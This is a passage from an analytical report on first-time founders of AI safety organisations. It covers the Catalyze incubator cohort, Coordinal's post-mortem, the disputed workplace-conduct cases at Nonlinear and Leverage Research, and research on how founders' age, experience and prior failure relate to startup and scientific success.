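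In its final report to donors on the pilot, Catalyze named Luthien, Wiser Human and Coordinal as three promising organisations. Coordinal is now dormant, and Luthien's founder has moved to another project. Catalyze's praise may have been reasonable at the time, but readers who saw only those three examples would not have known how many other organisations there were or how quickly their circumstances could change.

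By the time of Catalyze's report, Luthien, Wiser Human and Coordinal's two predecessors had together raised about $315,000, or 23% of the $1.4 million they had sought. Catalyze had aimed for at least 30% of its organisations, or four of the eleven, to raise more than $1 million each within a year. Neither Luthien nor Coordinal raised that much, and Catalyze has not published figures showing whether any others did.

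By March 2026, Catalyze claimed on its website, a copy of which is preserved as Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, that it had incubated about 15 organisations and that most had raised six- or seven-figure sums. If so, several members of the original cohort probably raised at least $100,000. Coordinal had raised more than that, but by March its founder had already decided to stop unless a funder rescued it.

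Participants' praise isn't a reliable guide either, because they can value a programme highly even when it doesn't produce what its organisers wanted. On average, people in the Catalyze programme estimated that it had sped up their work as founders by about 11 months, and Ronak Mehta of Coordinal could not imagine his organisation existing without it. The programmes may have helped him and Refine's participants a great deal, but Coordinal stopped and Refine missed its target completely.

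The cohort is also only a partial test of how junior people do when they start alignment groups. About seven of the eleven entries proposed technical research on alignment or control. Several founders had long careers in engineering, product development or risk management, though the descriptions rarely show whether they had led research or managed staff. Catalyze had selected the founders from a much larger group of applicants, so even a complete follow-up would cover only people who got into an incubator, not everyone who wants to start an organisation.

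### Coordinal's eighteen months

Both founders of Coordinal were in the cohort, though Coordinal is not among the eleven names. Mehta was there as the founder of Lyra Research, and Jacques Thibodeau as the founder of the stealth project. They teamed up at the end of January 2025, after Mehta had split from another potential co-founder he met through the programme.

Mehta published a post-mortem of Coordinal on 19 May 2026, and LessWrong's *AI safety and entrepreneurship* lists it among its resources for founders. Coordinal was meant to automate safety research. A researcher would ask the system to replicate a published result with some change, and AI agents would set up a secure computer, write the code, run the experiments and return a report. Mehta expected AI to accelerate research whatever he did, and wanted safety researchers to benefit sooner.

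Mehta and Thibodeau spent much of the first half of 2025 applying for grants and building a demonstration. They applied to four funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and got no grants. In April Mehta persuaded an investor who had rejected both of them during Catalyze to reconsider. They received $125,000 under an agreement that would later convert the money into shares. (Catalyze reported $110,000 from its network.) They had kept changing their minds about whether to be a non-profit, until Mehta got tired of the question and set up a company in a day.

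The money gave them some security, but they were afraid to spend it. Computing and contractors would take more than half, and the rest would cover two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months. They were also unsure about their direction and whether Thibodeau, a Canadian, could work in the United States. Over the summer they taught workshops for MATS, which Mehta thinks were mostly unsuccessful. They then built separate products and joined another accelerator. There they found that investors mainly wanted security products that plug into companies' existing systems, so a start-up that wanted strong funding had to give up much of its original safety aim.

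Mehta and Thibodeau split in October. The next month Mehta began working with someone he calls Leo, and they parted in late January 2026. Including the partnership that ended during Catalyze, this was his third split in a year. He speaks well of both later partners and gives few details. He showed both of them his account before publishing it, but neither wrote their own. Catalyze had hoped that at least 60% of participants would still be working with a co-founder from the programme four months after it ended. Mehta and Thibodeau were still working together at that point.

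Mehta then made a final push on two projects. The first was to run his system on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that Dhyani had helped the evaluation group METR build. Over a month, using about $30,000 of computing, he raised the average score, excluding outliers, from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 matches METR's reference solution. Only three of the seven tasks ended well above the reference, so a few high scores must have lifted the average. Still, on six of the seven tasks, the system reliably produced results without cheating the scoring.

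The second project was an app that any researcher could use. In mid-February Mehta showed it to a friend, who could not work out the interface. Mehta was burned out by then and decided to stop unless he got funding.

He had been talking since December to Coefficient Giving, which was interested in an organisation that could replicate research automatically. He sent it a one-year budget of $1 million, covering three engineers or researchers, the equivalent of two full-time contractors, a half-time operations chief and $250,000 of computing. Coefficient Giving declined in April, citing too little research experience. METR pointed him to its open jobs, but he did not pass the work trial.

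Mehta still has a working platform of about 350,000 lines of code, mostly written with AI tools, and a system for running the METR tasks. He also learned how to deploy software at scale and how to set up a company and wind one down. The company still exists on paper, and he might revive it. For now he does contract work on similar tools.

### Mistakes and bad luck

Mehta blames himself for many of the delays. He rarely thought anything was good enough to show people, so he kept adding features and found out very late that the app was confusing. He now wishes he had run the RE-Bench experiments six to ten months earlier and ignored the app. He could have run them then, at least from the summer, because the AI model he used had come out in May 2025. The experiments would have cost about a quarter of the $125,000 and given funders something concrete to judge.

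These are typical mistakes for somebody leading a project for the first time, and regular criticism from someone experienced might have prevented several of them. But advice could also make the problem worse. A funder who saw an early version told Mehta to improve the interface, so he spent much of the next year building a web app and the cloud systems behind it. An experienced lead might have asked whether the research worked well enough to justify building an interface.

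He also refused to estimate how much his work would reduce existential risk, because he thought the numbers would be meaningless. He now thinks he should have made the estimates, since funders wanted them. This lesson is more about fundraising than research, and an experienced founder would probably have learned it already.

Other problems would have affected almost anyone. Mehta found that companies building AI models and agent tools kept producing what he was working on. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code overtook his early system for directing AI agents, then gained features much like those of his program for running several agents at once. Other companies released oversight tools similar to his. His RE-Bench scores lost most of their value when newer models matched or beat them. He concludes that outsiders usually can't build general research tools before frontier developers do, because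 those companies need the same tools and have far more people.

An experienced lead might have foreseen this and chosen a narrower problem, such as a tool that only safety researchers want. But the bet wasn't obviously foolish, since Coefficient Giving was still interested in automated replication a year later. Mehta's conclusion applies less to work that AI companies have little commercial reason to do, such as More Light's protection of whistleblowers.

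Slow funding also affected experienced founders. Dhyani had more than a decade of engineering experience and raised money faster, yet Luthien changed its legal form partly because grants were too slow. Inexperience made the problem worse for Mehta, because Coefficient Giving said it refused him for his lack of research experience. He was also trying to be a manager, a research engineer and a cloud engineer at once, which would have been too much for most experienced people.

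Mehta claims that a small grant can be worse than none, because it keeps a founder going without paying for what the project needs. Coordinal's $125,000 came to $62,500 per founder, which is within the range of Hobbhahn's smaller starter package, at least for the first six months. But Coordinal needed a lot of computing power and spent much of its time looking for the next grant. Mehta thinks he needed 6 to 12 months without any fundraising.

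Mehta now suspects he might have done better as a funded independent researcher loosely connected to an existing group. That would have spared him most of the administration and at least two co-founder splits, though Claude Code would still have overtaken his tools.

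## Nonlinear and Leverage Research, and workplace conduct in lightly supervised groups

An employee of a small group is much less free to leave than Mehta and his partners at Coordinal, who split up as equals. The founder may set the employee's pay, judge their work and write the reference they need for their next job. If the group lives together, the founder may also control their housing, and in a small field the founder often knows the people who make grants. In a larger organisation these powers usually belong to different people, so an employee who has trouble with one can turn to another. A group of three has no personnel officer, and any board it has may consist of the founder's friends.

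Mistreatment of staff counts towards h, the harm an organisation does to others, in the earlier break-even calculation. Such mistreatment can be serious even if the group's research never matters.

Most public discussion of workplace conduct in lightly supervised groups has been about Nonlinear, which helped people start AI safety projects, and Leverage Research. Leverage mainly studied psychology and was never an alignment organisation, but it recruited from the same community. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported both, and had given Leverage a total of $80,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. Both cases are known because people complained, so they can help explain how small groups go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

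### Working and living with Nonlinear

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear in 2021, and Spartz's brother Drew was its third core member. They ran an incubator and, according to LessWrong's *Nonlinear (org)*, a service for applying to more than 30 AI safety funders at once. Emerson Spartz paid for most of Nonlinear's work himself. In the first half of 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $599,000, and Open Philanthropy gave $15,000.

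These details come from Ben Pace, who used to manage a shared office for Lightcone and published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023) in September 2023. Woods and Emerson Spartz were a couple, and all three founders lived together in rented homes, moving once or twice a month. Two women whom Pace calls Alice and Chloe lived and worked with them for part of 2022, and both had left by the end of July.

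Pace heard about them in March 2023, when Woods and Drew Spartz applied to visit his office. The referees Woods had listed were positive, but someone else told him that former employees felt taken advantage of and were afraid to say so. He spent 100 to 200 hours investigating and interviewed 10 to 15 people. He concluded that Alice and Chloe had had "quite horrendous experiences", and that Woods and Emerson Spartz were significantly responsible both for these and for the women's silence afterwards. He warned readers that he had searched for negative information and had not tried to give a balanced picture.

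After collecting the allegations, Pace talked to the three founders for about three hours and wrote a summary of their side, which Emerson Spartz approved. The fullest copy of *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* includes this summary, so readers can compare the two accounts on several points.

| Subject | What Pace reported | What Nonlinear's founders replied |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 a month plus living costs, with no clear rule on what Nonlinear would cover | Agreed on the amount; said they had wanted to avoid negotiating minor expenses |
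| Alice's project | She expected to control the $100,000 set aside for it, and quit on learning that Nonlinear would hold the money | The project had $250,000, and she quit because she wanted total control instead of 95% |
| Driving | The founders strongly encouraged Chloe to run errands by car for one to two months without a licence | Agreed that she drove without one; said she had been excited to learn and that the likely fines were small |
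| Drugs | The founders asked Alice to carry drugs across a border and told her it was safe | Agreed that they asked; said they had not pushed hard and dropped it on learning that she needed a prescription |
| Isolation | The founders advised the women against spending time with "low value people", including their families | Said the house was actively social and that they often paid for visitors to come |
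| Retaliation | Both women feared it, and Pace read some of Woods's texts as a veiled threat to Alice's career | Said Alice was spreading lies, and that the texts would look very different in full context |

The two sides largely agree about how Nonlinear arranged the women's work. They disagree mainly about how much pressure the founders applied and who was telling the truth. The founders said the experiment had gone poorly and that they would not repeat it.

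The dispute over Alice's project matters most for incubators. Nonlinear employed Alice, housed her, held the money for the project it was incubating, and could choose whether to recommend her to other funders. Even by the founders' account, she could not leave her job without also losing her home and her project. An incubator can easily acquire all these powers while trying to be generous. Refine also housed and paid its participants, who all recommended it highly, but only for three months, and it did not ask anyone to run its household.

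Pay was confusing even for the people receiving it. Chloe wrote in a comment that Spartz bought her a laptop and then counted it towards her January salary without prior agreement. Alice and Nonlinear disagreed about which month she first received a salary, and Pace could not settle it because nobody had kept proper records.

### Nonlinear's reply

Nonlinear said within days that it disputed 85 of Pace's claims. Its full reply, *Nonlinear's Evidence* (Woods, 2023), came out that December and ran to more than 70,000 words. Woods attributed most of the complaints to 2 of Nonlinear's 21 employees, who in her view had wanted more money and felt isolated and persecuted. She also attacked the credibility of one of them in detail, claiming the woman had made accusations against most of her previous employers.

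Pace had already acknowledged that several people doubted Alice's honesty. But he found that hardly anyone doubted Chloe's, and she described much the same household. Chloe wrote that she had to negotiate for basic things, such as a lift to a city half an hour away for a medical errand.

The figure of 21 employees is much higher than Pace's count of roughly four remote interns, one remote employee and the two women. Nonlinear seems to have counted everybody who had worked for it up to September 2023. The exact total matters less than who lived with the founders, and only Alice and Chloe did. The other 19 were content, but they could not have known much about what it was like to live in the house.

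### Criticism of the inquiry

*Effective Aspersions* (TracingWoodgrains, 2023), the most prominent critique of Pace's methods, compared him to a newspaper that spends months collecting every negative story about effective altruism and pays its hostile sources. Pace had promised to pay Alice and Chloe $5,000 each of his own money after publication, for their courage and the dozens of hours they had spent helping him.

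Nonlinear asked Pace for another week to send evidence before he published, and he refused. Someone involved in the decision later wrote that the extra evidence would probably not have been compelling, though it could have disproved some fairly minor points. The same person thought Nonlinear had applied undue pressure, including by threatening a libel suit. Another defender argued that most of the statements TracingWoodgrains called falsehoods were true.

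The critics seem right that Pace should have waited the extra week. He had been looking into Nonlinear for six months, and seven more days would have done little harm and might have let him correct some mistakes. A threat of legal action is a reason to be careful about delay, but also to get the details right. The payments are harder to judge. They may have tempted people to exaggerate, but the two women had good reason to stay silent, and Pace disclosed the money.

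These criticisms do not change the facts both sides accept. They matter more for the retaliation claims and the portrayal of the founders' character, which depend on whom Pace chose to ask and what he chose to quote. No court or independent investigator appears to have examined all the evidence, so those disputes remain unresolved.

Pace gathered the evidence, judged it and published the result because nobody else was responsible for doing so. An independent director could have looked into the complaints privately in 2022, while the women still worked at Nonlinear.

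### Leverage's trainers

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 and led it throughout the period its members now call Leverage 1.0, which ended in 2019. The organisation's own account, quoted in LessWrong's *Leverage Research*, describes an informal collaboration in which researchers chose their own projects. At its peak it had almost 45 members, who worked across several linked bodies, including the non-profit itself and a for-profit training company, Paradigm Academy.

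An anonymous outsider with friends in the group described its working life in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021). Perhaps half the members lived and worked in an apartment building that Leverage ran. Members signed agreements restricting what they could publish. Paid members were expected to have sessions with a trainer who used "charting", a technique Anders had developed for changing people's beliefs and moods. The author described the trainer as part manager and part therapist, since the same person evaluated members' work and discussed their private difficulties. Some people found charting very helpful, but others told the author it had left them feeling dissociated in ways they struggled to reverse.

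Leverage's human resources representative denied that charting was mandatory, but another commenter replied that individual trainers expected it regardless of official policy. Both may be right, because employees can find it hard to decline something "optional" that their manager recommends. The representative also confirmed that Anders had had three long-term consensual relationships with women who worked for Leverage or its affiliates, and that there was no policy on staff relationships.

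Zoe Curzi, a former member, published her own account in October 2021. In a passage that a commenter copied into the discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, she recalled a trainer telling her that her funding was in question. The trainer said that both they and Anders doubted her commitment and worried about her progress in "debugging", the group's term for working through psychological obstacles. If her memory is accurate, what she revealed about herself in debugging could affect whether she kept her income. The commenter noted that the passage does not make clear how much of this came from Anders and how much from the people around him.

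Other members remember Leverage fondly. Olli Payne found its workshop so useful that he set out to get a job there. But he started at Paradigm in August 2019, two months after the original collaboration disbanded, so his employment there is weak evidence about the earlier years. Another former member called the intellectual environment the best of their life. They said the worst part was hostility from outsiders, including hate mail, so public accusations can hurt the employees they are meant to protect.

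### Leverage's inquiry into itself

After Curzi's essay, Leverage commissioned an inquiry led by Matthew Fallshaw, a board member of Paradigm. He contacted 45 current and former members and interviewed 15. Almost all of the 15 described their experience as positive overall, though most also recalled very difficult periods. A small minority were unsure whether it had been good or bad for them. Most disagreed with Curzi's general picture of Leverage but thought she was describing her own experience honestly.

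The inquiry estimated that three to five of about 43 members (7% to 12%) may have had very negative experiences, mostly between 2017 and 2019. The estimate deserves some credit because the inquiry reached it even though nearly everyone it interviewed was positive. But the true figure could be higher, because two-thirds of the people Fallshaw contacted did not give an interview, and someone who had suffered at Leverage might well have avoided talking to a board member of its sister company.

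Fear of speaking out seems to have been widespread. A Paradigm board member tried to reduce it by telling former members that they were free to criticise Anders and the organisations. He explained that just over half of the group had signed an information-sharing agreement, and that it had never been legally binding. Such an agreement can still keep people quiet for years if they think it is enforceable or feel bound by a promise.

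To offset the risk of speaking out, a group of outside donors gave Curzi $15,000 and set aside $85,000 for people who came forward with similar accounts. According to LessWrong, the offer originally covered only negative information, and the donors later extended it to positive accounts. The original terms had the same flaw that critics saw in Pace's payments.

There is still no agreed history of the group. Lydia Laurenson later wrote a more detailed article. *The Inside Story of Leverage Research*, a post about her article, includes criticism from Oliver Habryka, a former Leverage intern. He thought almost everything in the article was literally true, but that it omitted lies by Leverage staff and an attempt to take over the Centre for Effective Altruism. He also thought several people had suffered psychotic breaks at Leverage. The inquiry's published summary does not address these serious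 accusations.

### How the two cases compare

| | Nonlinear in 2022 | Leverage until 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Two founders who were a couple, and the brother of one of them | Anders, with trainers who also assessed members' work |
| Shared living | Everyone in one house, often abroad | Perhaps half the members in one building |
| Power over careers | Pay, project money and introductions to funders | Pay, progress through the group's training and permission to publish |
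| Routes for complaint | The founders | A handbook with a complaints procedure, but trainers and managers were often the same people |

Nonlinear was tiny, but Leverage had more people than most alignment organisations discussed so far, and it had a written complaints procedure. A larger staff and a written procedure don't protect employees if every complaint ends up with the same few people.

In both cases, people got help from outside first. A friend of Chloe's told her to leave at once and offered to pay for her flight. In the Leverage case, somebody suggested that people take complaints to the community health contact at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had no connection to the group. An independent contact also has to keep secrets reliably, and in the same discussion this one apologised for having once passed a confidential draft, on an unrelated subject, to the team of the person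 the draft criticised.

### Does inexperience explain misconduct?

Neither group's founders fit the usual worry about juniors who have never managed anyone. Woods had co-founded a charity in 2013 and had worked in effective altruism for about ten years. Emerson Spartz had run a media company called Dose. Pace found negative employee reviews of Dose, at least one from Spartz's time as chief executive, though more than half came after he had sold the company. At Leverage, the worst reported experiences came when Anders had been in charge for at least six years, so he had plenty of experience by then, but all of it came from running Leverage his own way.

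Inexperienced founders may still be more likely to drift into such arrangements without noticing the danger. One commenter under Pace's post blamed "bad engineering" more than bad character, because the founders had built a workplace with poor boundaries that nobody was likely to enjoy. Another replied that intimidating people who complain is a failure of integrity. Both explanations could apply to the same group. A first-time employer may honestly think that free rent and a family atmosphere are generous. An experienced adviser could explain the risks, but this will help much less if the employer already understands them and doesn't care.

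Employees' inexperience probably matters too. Someone in their first job in the field may not know which of their employer's habits are normal, and may believe the founder speaks for the whole community. A commenter on Curzi's essay warned that newcomers can't tell who has standing in the movement and assume that anyone who acts important is important.

Nobody has measured how common misconduct is in small safety groups. Another commenter in that discussion estimated that there were about 50 small groups in the effective altruist and rationalist communities and worried about their quality. Dividing the two well-known scandals by 50 would not give the rate of misconduct, because most people with bad experiences never publish them and Leverage was not really a small group. Pace gave 85% odds that Alice and Chloe had been more dependent on their bosses than employees at any other organisation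 he knew in the field. If he was right, Nonlinear was an extreme case, and other small groups should look better.

Misconduct also occurs in large organisations with personnel departments, and their staff don't always trust the official channels. The University of Leeds' *RC Insights exec summary* (2023) reports that consultation respondents asked for a confidential way to report concerns that was independent of human resources. Fixer Friday's newsletter *They have stopped telling you* reports that an employment tribunal upheld 11 of an astrophysics professor's 14 complaints of detrimental treatment at Cambridge University. In one instance, the person she had complained about drafted the rejection of her complaint.

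The professor could at least go to a tribunal. An assistant with no clear contract, whose employer moves between countries every few weeks, may not know which country's law applies. So founders' inexperience at most partly explains misconduct, but staff in small groups have fewer places to seek help when it happens.

### What safeguards would cost a group of three

Written contracts are the cheapest safeguard. Pace recommended that anyone working with Nonlinear's founders have a written contract, a salary paid into their own bank account, and a written record of every financial agreement. For a group of three, this might take a few days' work and a lawyer's fee. Contracts would have settled when Alice's pay began, whether a laptop counted as salary, and who controlled the money for her project, but they would have done little about fear of retaliation.

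Having an independent director takes more time. A founder who spends two days preparing for each of four meetings a year uses about 3% of their working time. The director also has to know enough to ask awkward questions, and such people are scarce in this field. Staff should be able to contact the director without going through the founder, or the director will hear about the workplace only from the person who runs it. Experienced outsiders on Redwood's board could not slow its hiring, so a director without the votes or the will to overrule a founder may achieve very little.

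A fiscal sponsor can employ the staff, run the payroll and hold the grant. If it charged 8% of a group's income, three people funded at Hobbhahn's suggested rate of $100,000 to $300,000 each would pay $24,000 to $72,000 a year, roughly what a part-time administrator might cost. The sponsor needs the authority to investigate complaints and freeze spending, but it should have no other power over the staff. Nonlinear held the money for Alice's project, much as a sponsor would, but the people who controlled the money were also her employers and housemates. A sponsor that depends on fees also has a reason not to upset its larger clients.

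Reference checks place almost no burden on the group, but their usefulness depends on whom the funder asks. Woods's referees were positive, and somebody who had worked for her told Pace to be suspicious of any reference from a person who had never been "below Kat in power". A grantmaker should therefore speak to former subordinates whom the founder didn't choose. Three half-hour calls for each of 40 grants would take 60 hours, or about a week and a half of one person's work. First-time founders have no former subordinates, so the grantmaker would have to speak to former collaborators instead. Even good checks would have come too early in the case of Nonlinear's largest grant, which it received when Alice and Chloe were still there or had only just left.

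Separating work from home may be the most useful change for a group that lives together. Employees would need enough cash to rent elsewhere, which is expensive in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The reorganised Leverage, with only five staff, reports having defined roles, set working hours, clear reporting lines and a separation between work and personal lives, so a very small organisation can manage at least these. Leverage's FAQ on the major mistakes of its first eight years also includes a heading on the institution's design.

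### What funders had adopted by 2026

None of the main AI safety funders appears to have published a rule requiring new groups to have an independent director, written contracts or a way for staff to complain to someone other than the founder. Some may ask about these things privately. Open Philanthropy promised extra due diligence on new organisations in its 2025 call, and Manifund checks that grants are legal and legitimate, but neither has said publicly whether its checks include talking to a founder's former staff. Apollo had a fiscal sponsor and an experienced operations chief from the start, and other groups could do the same.

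Busy grantmakers may not notice a bad employer, so some help might have to come from others. People discussing Curzi's essay suggested publishing evaluations of organisations and paying for lawyers to defend people who speak out. Published criticism might put off applicants, and an evaluator who didn't give the organisation a proper chance to respond could repeat Pace's mistakes.

A grant agreement could require the group to give every employee a contract and the name of someone at the funder they can contact in confidence. This would be almost no burden for a group of three, but the funder would need someone with the time and skill to investigate what employees reported.

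## Founder age and experience in studies of startups and science

Alignment has too few organisations, most of them too young, for anyone to work out how much a founder's age or experience matters. Economists have much larger samples of ordinary companies, and other researchers have studied the careers of thousands of scientists. Their results are at best a rough guide to alignment, but they bear on the claims that people should get experience before founding anything and that a failed organisation at least trains the people who ran it.

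Age and experience usually rise together, so one is easy to mistake for the other. An engineer who moves into alignment at 45 is older than most people in the field but may never have led research. Hobbhahn was running Apollo at 27 but had already published work in the field.

### How old successful founders are

*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses linked American tax and census records on firms, their owners and their workers to study about 2.7 million people who founded businesses between 2007 and 2014. It leaves out sole proprietorships and businesses without employees, and counts a firm as new only if none of its sites had been active before.

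The researchers identified founders in two ways. Partnerships and some corporations must file a tax form for each owner, so the researchers used wage records to find which owners also worked at the firm, and counted those as founders. Other corporations file no such form, so the researchers counted their three highest-paid workers in the first year. Where they could check this second method, it identified 90% of the owners who worked at their firms, but it also included some employees who owned no part of the firm. The results were similar under both definitions.

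They then ranked firms by how many people they employed five years after hiring their first worker.

| Firms | Founders' mean age at founding |
|---|---|
| All new firms | 41.9 |
| Fastest-growing 5% | 42.1 |
| Fastest-growing 1% | 43.7 |
| Fastest-growing 0.1% | 45.0 |
| Firms that another company bought or that went public | 46.7 |

Founders in technology were not much younger, with a mean age of 43.2 across high-tech industries. Computing and wireless telecoms had the youngest technology founders, with mean ages from 38.5 to 40.8. Founders of venture-backed firms in New York averaged 38.7.

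These averages could simply reflect how many people of each age start firms, so the researchers also estimated founders' chance of success at each age. A 50-year-old founder was about twice as likely as a 30-year-old founder to build one of the fastest-growing 0.1% of firms. Founders under 25 very rarely did so well, those between 25 and 35 all had similar chances, and the chances rose again after 35 and after 46.

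Founder age made a large difference only to the odds of extreme success. Firms with founders under 30 were somewhat more likely to close and slightly less likely to be among the fastest-growing 10%. A funder who wants most new alignment groups to survive therefore has less reason to worry about age than a funder who expects one group in a thousand to produce nearly all the value.

### Experience in the same industry

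The researchers also traced about 2.5 million founders through 20 million earlier jobs. Of those who had never worked in the broad sector of their new firm, 0.11% built one of the fastest-growing 0.1% of firms. The rate was 0.22% for founders with at least three years in the sector, and 0.26% for those with three years in the same narrow industry. (All three rates are above 0.1% because the most successful firms tend to have more founders.) The most experienced group therefore succeeded at more than twice the rate of founders new to the sector, but such success was rare even for them.

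Founders with industry experience did better than others of the same age, and older founders did better than younger ones with similar industry experience, so neither advantage fully explains the other. Older founders may have more savings, contacts or general management experience. Some may also have founded firms before, but the researchers could not test this because their records of earlier founding were too short.

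Three years in the industry was enough to count as long experience, which is the most encouraging detail for junior alignment researchers because someone can have that much before turning 30. The study counted any job in the industry, whether or not it involved leading anything. The results support Nanda's advice to work in the field before founding a group there, but they give no reason to wait for middle age and do not test whether founders should first have been managers.

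### Whether failure trains founders

Hobbhahn argued that little would be lost if funders backed organisations that failed, partly because people would keep the skills they gained there. If so, founders who have failed once should do better on their next attempt than first-time founders.

Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, followed 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that raised venture capital up to 2000. They called a company successful if it had gone public, or filed to, by the end of 2007. After adjusting for industry, year, location and the investors' experience, among other things, they estimated a 20.9% chance of success for first-time founders and 21.8% for those whose previous company had failed. Founders who had previously succeeded had a 30.3% chance. (People often quote slightly different rates of 18%, 20% and 30%, which Lerner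 (2010), in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, gave before the paper appeared in print.)

The gap in success rates between founders who had failed before and first-time founders was 0.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Gompers and colleagues concluded that experience alone had not improved founders' odds of success.

Counting each company once, instead of each founder, gave a more favourable result for failed founders. Companies with only first-time founders had a 17.1% chance of success, compared with 21.3% for those with a founder who had failed before. But the gap shrank from 4.2 percentage points to 1.2 when companies were compared within each investor's portfolio. Part of the apparent benefit of having failed may therefore come from having better investors the second time.

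Even these modest benefits may overstate how much failure helps, because most failed founders never started a second venture-backed company. From the numbers in the paper, about 7% of founders whose first company failed had started another by 2000, compared with about 12% of those whose first company succeeded. Investors probably backed the more promising of the failed founders, so a typical one might have done worse.

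The sample could also understate what founders learn, because it leaves out companies that never raised venture capital, and some "first-time" founders may have run one before. Studies that cover a wider range of founders have had more mixed results. *A Market for Lemons* (2017) cites one by Eggers and Song that found success after failure, and another by Toft-Kehler, Wennberg and Kim in which founders failed after succeeding and then succeeded again.

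Gompers and colleagues measured only whether founders succeeded with another company, but founders can also apply what they learned in other settings. Redwood's leaders learned from two disappointing research programmes without founding a second organisation. A failed founder may also become a much better employee or research manager.

Hobbhahn's conclusion doesn't depend heavily on this point. The earlier break-even calculation valued a failed team at 1 and a lasting one at 10. If a failed team were worth 0, a team whose members could do work worth 3 elsewhere would need a 35% chance of lasting to break even, instead of 28%. A team whose members would otherwise contribute nothing would need a 5% chance, instead of 0%. So a funder can doubt that failure teaches people much and still support teams whose members have no good alternative.

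### Who backs a first-time founder

In the same data, Gompers and colleagues found that first-time founders did much better with investors at the 75th percentile of experience than with investors at the 25th.

| Founder's history | Chance of success with a less experienced investor | With a more experienced investor |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 14.3% | 20.9% |
| Previous company failed | 17.7% | 25.9% |
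| Previous company succeeded | 31.6% | 32.2% |

Having an experienced investor was associated with a success rate 6.6 points higher for first-time founders, which is more than the largest estimated benefit of having failed before. Investor experience made almost no difference for founders who had already succeeded.

Experienced investors may give better advice, or they may be better at picking promising newcomers. The table fits both explanations, because a proven founder needs less advice and is easier to pick, since anyone can see their record. Funders should pay for something like an incubator or a senior adviser if advice matters most, and for more careful selection if picking does. Both would need experienced people's time, which is scarce in alignment.

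It is just as hard to tell how much a junior scientist gains from working with an eminent one. Juniors with eminent supervisors may go on to better careers, but eminent scientists can choose whom they take on, so these juniors may have been stronger to begin with.

Gompers and colleagues found that timing mattered too. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who started their first company at a good time in a good industry tended to choose well again, and their first company's timing predicted their later success better than whether it had outperformed similar companies. They may have had real skill in timing, but a success also makes it easier to attract staff, customers and money for the next company. Apollo's start was well timed too, but a single case can't show whether its founders were skilled at timing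 or lucky.

### When scientists do their most cited work

Studies of scientists' careers are a closer comparison than studies of company founders for someone who wants to choose research questions and work on them alone.

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues identified each scientist's most cited paper, counting citations in the first ten years after publication. Their sample included 2,887 physicists and scientists in other fields, according to EASE's *Evolution of impact and productivity* (2017), a short notice for science editors. The most cited paper was equally likely to be a scientist's first, last or any in between.

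Most of these papers did appear within 20 years of the scientist's first publication. To find out why, the researchers kept each scientist's yearly number of papers the same but shuffled the citations among that scientist's papers. The shuffled careers looked like the real ones, so scientists were more likely to publish their best-known work in some years only because they published more papers in those years.

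The researchers described a paper's citations, c, with a simple model:

c = Q × p

The model treats p, the potential of a particular project, as luck. Q is how well a given scientist usually turns that potential into citations, and it stayed stable throughout careers. Under this model, scientists don't get better at producing highly cited papers as they gain experience.

This seems to favour giving juniors independence early, but the researchers didn't compare supervised scientists with unsupervised ones. A scientist's early papers often owe something to a supervisor and the later ones to students, so a steady Q may hide large changes in what the scientist contributed. The result held for single-author papers, but people who publish alone may still get help from colleagues. The main sample included only scientists who had published for at least 20 years, although the pattern was the same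 when the researchers included everyone.

The model does help explain why it is so hard to judge a junior researcher on one project. On a logarithmic scale, the researchers estimated a variance of 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q, with no correlation between the two. Lasting differences between scientists therefore explain about 18% of the variation between single papers (0.21 out of 1.14), and the rest is luck. If we average over n papers, the share that reflects lasting differences is

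0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n)

This comes to 53% for five papers and 69% for ten. A fellowship that ends in one paper gives a funder little evidence about the fellow, and some of the work may be the mentor's. Even with an estimate of Q, a funder still couldn't tell whether somebody has good research taste, because a scientist could have a high Q by reliably choosing better problems or by reliably doing better experiments.

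### The rising age of great discoveries

Over the 20th century, Nobel laureates in science came to do their prize-winning work later in life. In *Age dynamics in scientific creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) studied 525 science laureates from 1901 to 2008 (Graber, *Age for Nobel-Winning Work Rises*). Before 1905, about two-thirds did the work before they were 40 and about 20% before they were 30 (Kellogg School of Management, 2011). By 2000, almost nobody in physics, chemistry or medicine did it before 30, though 19% in physics still did it by 40. The average age for prize-winning physics since 1980 was 48, according to the paper's manuscript version.

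The rise is too large to dismiss, even though the early group was small. It is also compatible with Sinatra and colleagues' finding that a scientist's best paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they publish. If scientists finish their training later, they publish their first paper later, and their best paper comes at a higher age.

Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, linked the change to the rising age at which people complete doctorates. He suggested that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. He also found that great innovators had not made up for their less productive early years by achieving more after middle age. Longer training therefore reduces what they achieve over their careers, particularly if raw ability is highest in youth.

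Young physicists did unusually well in the 1920s and 1930s, while quantum mechanics was developing. Weinberg suggested that older knowledge had become less relevant to their work, and that never having learned the older ways of thinking may have helped them. The share of great work in physics that was theoretical also peaked in this period, in 1933.

Because the sample contains only people who made great discoveries, it can't show how likely a scientist of 28 or 48 is to make one. It also doesn't show whether the young laureates worked independently or under someone senior.

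### The people these studies leave out

Azoulay and colleagues could compare only people who had founded firms, and older people may have been choosier about founding one. A 50-year-old with a senior job gives up more by leaving and may do so only for an unusually good idea.

The earlier break-even table suggests how large this effect might be. Suppose two people are equally able, and both have ideas whose chances of lasting are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The younger could do work worth 3 elsewhere, so founds an organisation only when its chance is above 28%. The older could do work worth 5, so waits for a chance above 50%. The younger person's organisations will then last 64% of the time and the older person's 75%, despite their equal ability. If this explained the whole age gap, the younger person could match the older one immediately by turning down weaker ideas, and would gain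 nothing from waiting 20 years.

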